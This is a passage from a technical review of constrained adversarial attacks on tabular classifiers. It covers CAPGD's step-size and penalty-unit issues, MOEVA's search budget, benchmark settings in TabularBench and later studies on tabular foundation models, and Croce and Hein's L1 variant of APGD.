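The study reports only CAA's results, so either stage could have caused the failure. MOEVA has a known weakness of this kind. On LCLD with TabTransformer, raising its budget from 100 to 1,000 generations increased CAA's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 10.5%. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to MOEVA's competing objectives, which can lead it to discard a valid adversarial record in favour of another compromise between them. With a population ten times larger, success no longer fell as the search went on, but the attack took 3.4 times as long.

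Extra generations made almost no difference at ε = 0.5 on LCLD with STG, the pair with the largest increase at ε = 5. This is slight evidence against MOEVA as the cause. If MOEVA doesn't use ε during its search and only checks the distance at the end, a larger ε cannot make it worse, so CAPGD must be the cause. CAA's pseudocode passes ε to both attacks but does not show what MOEVA does with it.

Someone could settle the question by running CAPGD alone at limits of 1 and 5, once with the usual first step of 2ε and once with a first step of 2 at both limits. If the increase disappears with the shorter step, the 2ε rule causes it. Until this is tested, a tester can avoid the problem by also running the attack at smaller limits and counting a record as flipped if any run succeeds.

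### Penalty weights and units

A more general version of the penalised loss would give each relation a weight $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(x)=l(h(x),y)-\sum_i \lambda_i\,penalty(x,\omega_i)$$

In CAPGD, all the weights are 1, so the attack depends on the units of the features. If a rule compares two amounts in euros, switching to cents multiplies its penalty by 100, which has the same effect as setting $\lambda_i=100$.

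The model does not depend on units in this way. In Simonetto and colleagues' sample code for TabularBench, a scaler maps every numerical feature to its position between its minimum and maximum before the model uses it. The rules, by contrast, contain values such as 36 and 60 months, so the attack most likely evaluates them in the original units. If feature $x_j$ has range $r_j$ and scaled value $u_j$, the chain rule gives

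$$\frac{\partial\,penalty}{\partial u_j}=r_j\,\frac{\partial\,penalty}{\partial x_j}$$

A rule about features with large ranges therefore has a steep penalty in the scaled space where the attack moves.

Suppose a rule limits a loan to the applicant's annual income, which the attacker can't change. Loan amounts span 40,000 euros. One move raises the model's loss by 0.5 but takes the loan 10 euros over the limit. At the new point, the model's gradient has length 1 and is nonzero only for one other feature.

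| Unit of money | Penalty for the excess | Length of the penalty's gradient | Share of the next step that goes to the other feature | Did the move count as progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 10 | 40,000 | 0.000025 | No |
| Thousands of euros | 0.01 | 40 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Millions of euros | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.999 | Yes |

The three rows describe the same applicant, model and rule. With amounts in euros, the move counts as a failure and may cause the step size to be halved, and the next step only reduces the loan. With amounts in millions of euros, the rule violation has little effect on the attack, which may return the invalid record as its best point.

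No single weight suits all rules, because a large penalty outweighs the model's loss and a small one allows the attack to select invalid records. One remedy would be to divide each penalty by the range of the quantities it compares, so that violations of the same relative size receive the same penalty. MOEVA avoids the problem by treating misclassification, distance and constraint violation as separate objectives.

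The papers on CAPGD report no tests of penalty weights. Removing some of CTU's rules, as was done in the experiments, lowers the total penalty but also makes more records valid, so those experiments don't isolate the effect of weight. Rerunning CAPGD on CTU and LCLD with all penalties multiplied by 0.01, 0.1 and 10 would isolate it. If the results changed much, the weight would be a more important setting than the iteration count, and users currently set it unintentionally when they choose their units.

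### Settings in later studies

TabularBench uses the 2024 attack paper's defaults of ε = 0.5, ten CAPGD iterations and 100 MOEVA generations. Simonetto and colleagues also tested that paper's alternative budgets on adversarially trained models, with or without synthetic training data. They found that the best defences remained robust when either stage of CAA had more iterations. On URL at ε = 5, the best TabNet model kept a robust accuracy above 40%, while TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to 0%. The 40% figure may overstate robustness, since CAA can miss solutions at that ε.

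The benchmark applies ε = 0.5 to datasets with very different numbers of features. If the change is spread evenly, each feature can move by 6.3% of its range on URL, but by only 0.3% on the malware dataset, which has 24,222 features. CAA lowered accuracy on the malware dataset by at most two points, and Simonetto and colleagues describe the models as completely robust. But the test may have been weak because each feature could change so little, and there are no reported results for a larger ε.

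Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, applied the attacks to TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Such models are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify new records using labelled examples supplied alongside them. The researchers kept the usual defaults and also tried 5 and 20 CAPGD iterations and limits of 0.25 and 1. They tested these changes only on CAA, reasoning that the results would represent both attacks because CAA includes CAPGD.

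The study's figures undermine that argument. On URL, CAPGD leaves TabICL with 82.9% robust accuracy and CAA leaves it with 20.2%, so MOEVA accounts for most of the successes. In such a case, the small effect of CAPGD's iteration count on CAA provides almost no information about CAPGD itself. According to an appendix, foundation models seem more affected by CAPGD's iteration count than other models are.

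Djilani and colleagues also found that raising ε from 0.5 to 1 made little difference except on WiDS. But on URL, raising MOEVA's budget from 50 to 200 generations more than halved robust accuracy. The shorter search therefore missed many solutions, and its limited budget, rather than the models' robustness, probably explains why raising ε had so little effect.

The study also shows how well CAPGD's results repeat, because it reused TabularBench's neural networks. On 14 of the 15 dataset-model pairs, its robust accuracies under CAPGD are within 2.3 points of those from 2024. The exception is TabTransformer on LCLD, where robust accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 27.1% in 2024, a gap much larger than the variation between seeds. Removing any component in the 2024 ablation also changed the result for this pair substantially, so it may be unusually sensitive to small changes in the code or the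 test records.

None of these studies tuned CAPGD's first step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* varied the step size on tabular data, but for plain PGD. With ten iterations, longer steps made that attack stronger. This mildly supports starting with a long step when the attack has few iterations, though not 2ε specifically.

### New rules for the L1 distance

Croce and Hein did not assume that APGD's constants would work everywhere. When they extended their attack to the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, in *Mind the Box* (2021), they replaced most of the original rules.

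| Rule | APGD for L2 and L∞ | APGD for L1 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 2ε | ε |
| Pixel values changed per step | All with a non-zero gradient | 20% at first, later two thirds as many as the best point so far has changed |
| Momentum | α = 0.75 | None |
| Checkpoints | Windows shrink from 22% to 6% of the budget | Every 4% of the budget |
| Sign of progress | The loss rises often enough and reaches new highs | The number of values changed per step falls by more than 5% |
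| Response to poor progress | Halve the step | Divide the step by 1.5, down to ε/10 |
| Response to good progress | Keep the step | Reset the step to ε |
| Return to the best point | When the step shrinks | When the step is at ε |

The reason is the shape of the feasible region. Under the L1 distance alone, the steepest step uses the whole limit on the single most influential pixel value. But each value must stay between 0 and 1, so once the first reaches its bound, the step uses the rest on the next most influential one. For ε = 12, Croce and Hein put the expected number of changed values at roughly 24 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing so few at a time would be slow, so the attack starts by changing many values and then reduces the number.

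Croce and Hein also corrected the projection. Earlier attacks projected onto the L1 limit first and then clipped each value to its bounds, which leaves parts of the allowed region unreachable. For example, suppose two values start at 0.9 and 0.5, each with an upper bound of 1, and the L1 limit is 0.4. If a step moves them to 1.3 and 0.7, projecting onto the limit gives 1.2 and 0.6, and clipping then reduces the first to 1.0, for a total change of only 0.2. The exact projection gives 1.0 and 0.7, a total change of 0.3. In Croce and Hein's tests, the exact projection improved nearly every attack.

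Tabular data has the same problem under the L2 distance if CAPGD clips after projecting. Many counts in the phishing data can be zero, and a gradient that pushes them below zero wastes part of the allowed distance. If half of a step's squared length points out of bounds, the first move uses only 71% of that distance. With a constant gradient and a step of 2ε, later moves never get beyond about 85%.

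CAPGD's region differs from an image attack's at least as much as the L1 region does, but Simonetto and colleagues kept APGD's rules for the size and spread of each move. Djilani and colleagues describe CaFA (2024), which handles the region differently by first running a tabular form of PGD and then projecting the results onto rules mined from the data. They did not test it because its rule mining does not scale to the number of constraints in their datasets.

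The L1 version's limit on how many features change could be especially useful for counts. In the earlier example with 36 counts, it would let the attack focus on 25 of them and change each by enough that rounding doesn't undo the changes.
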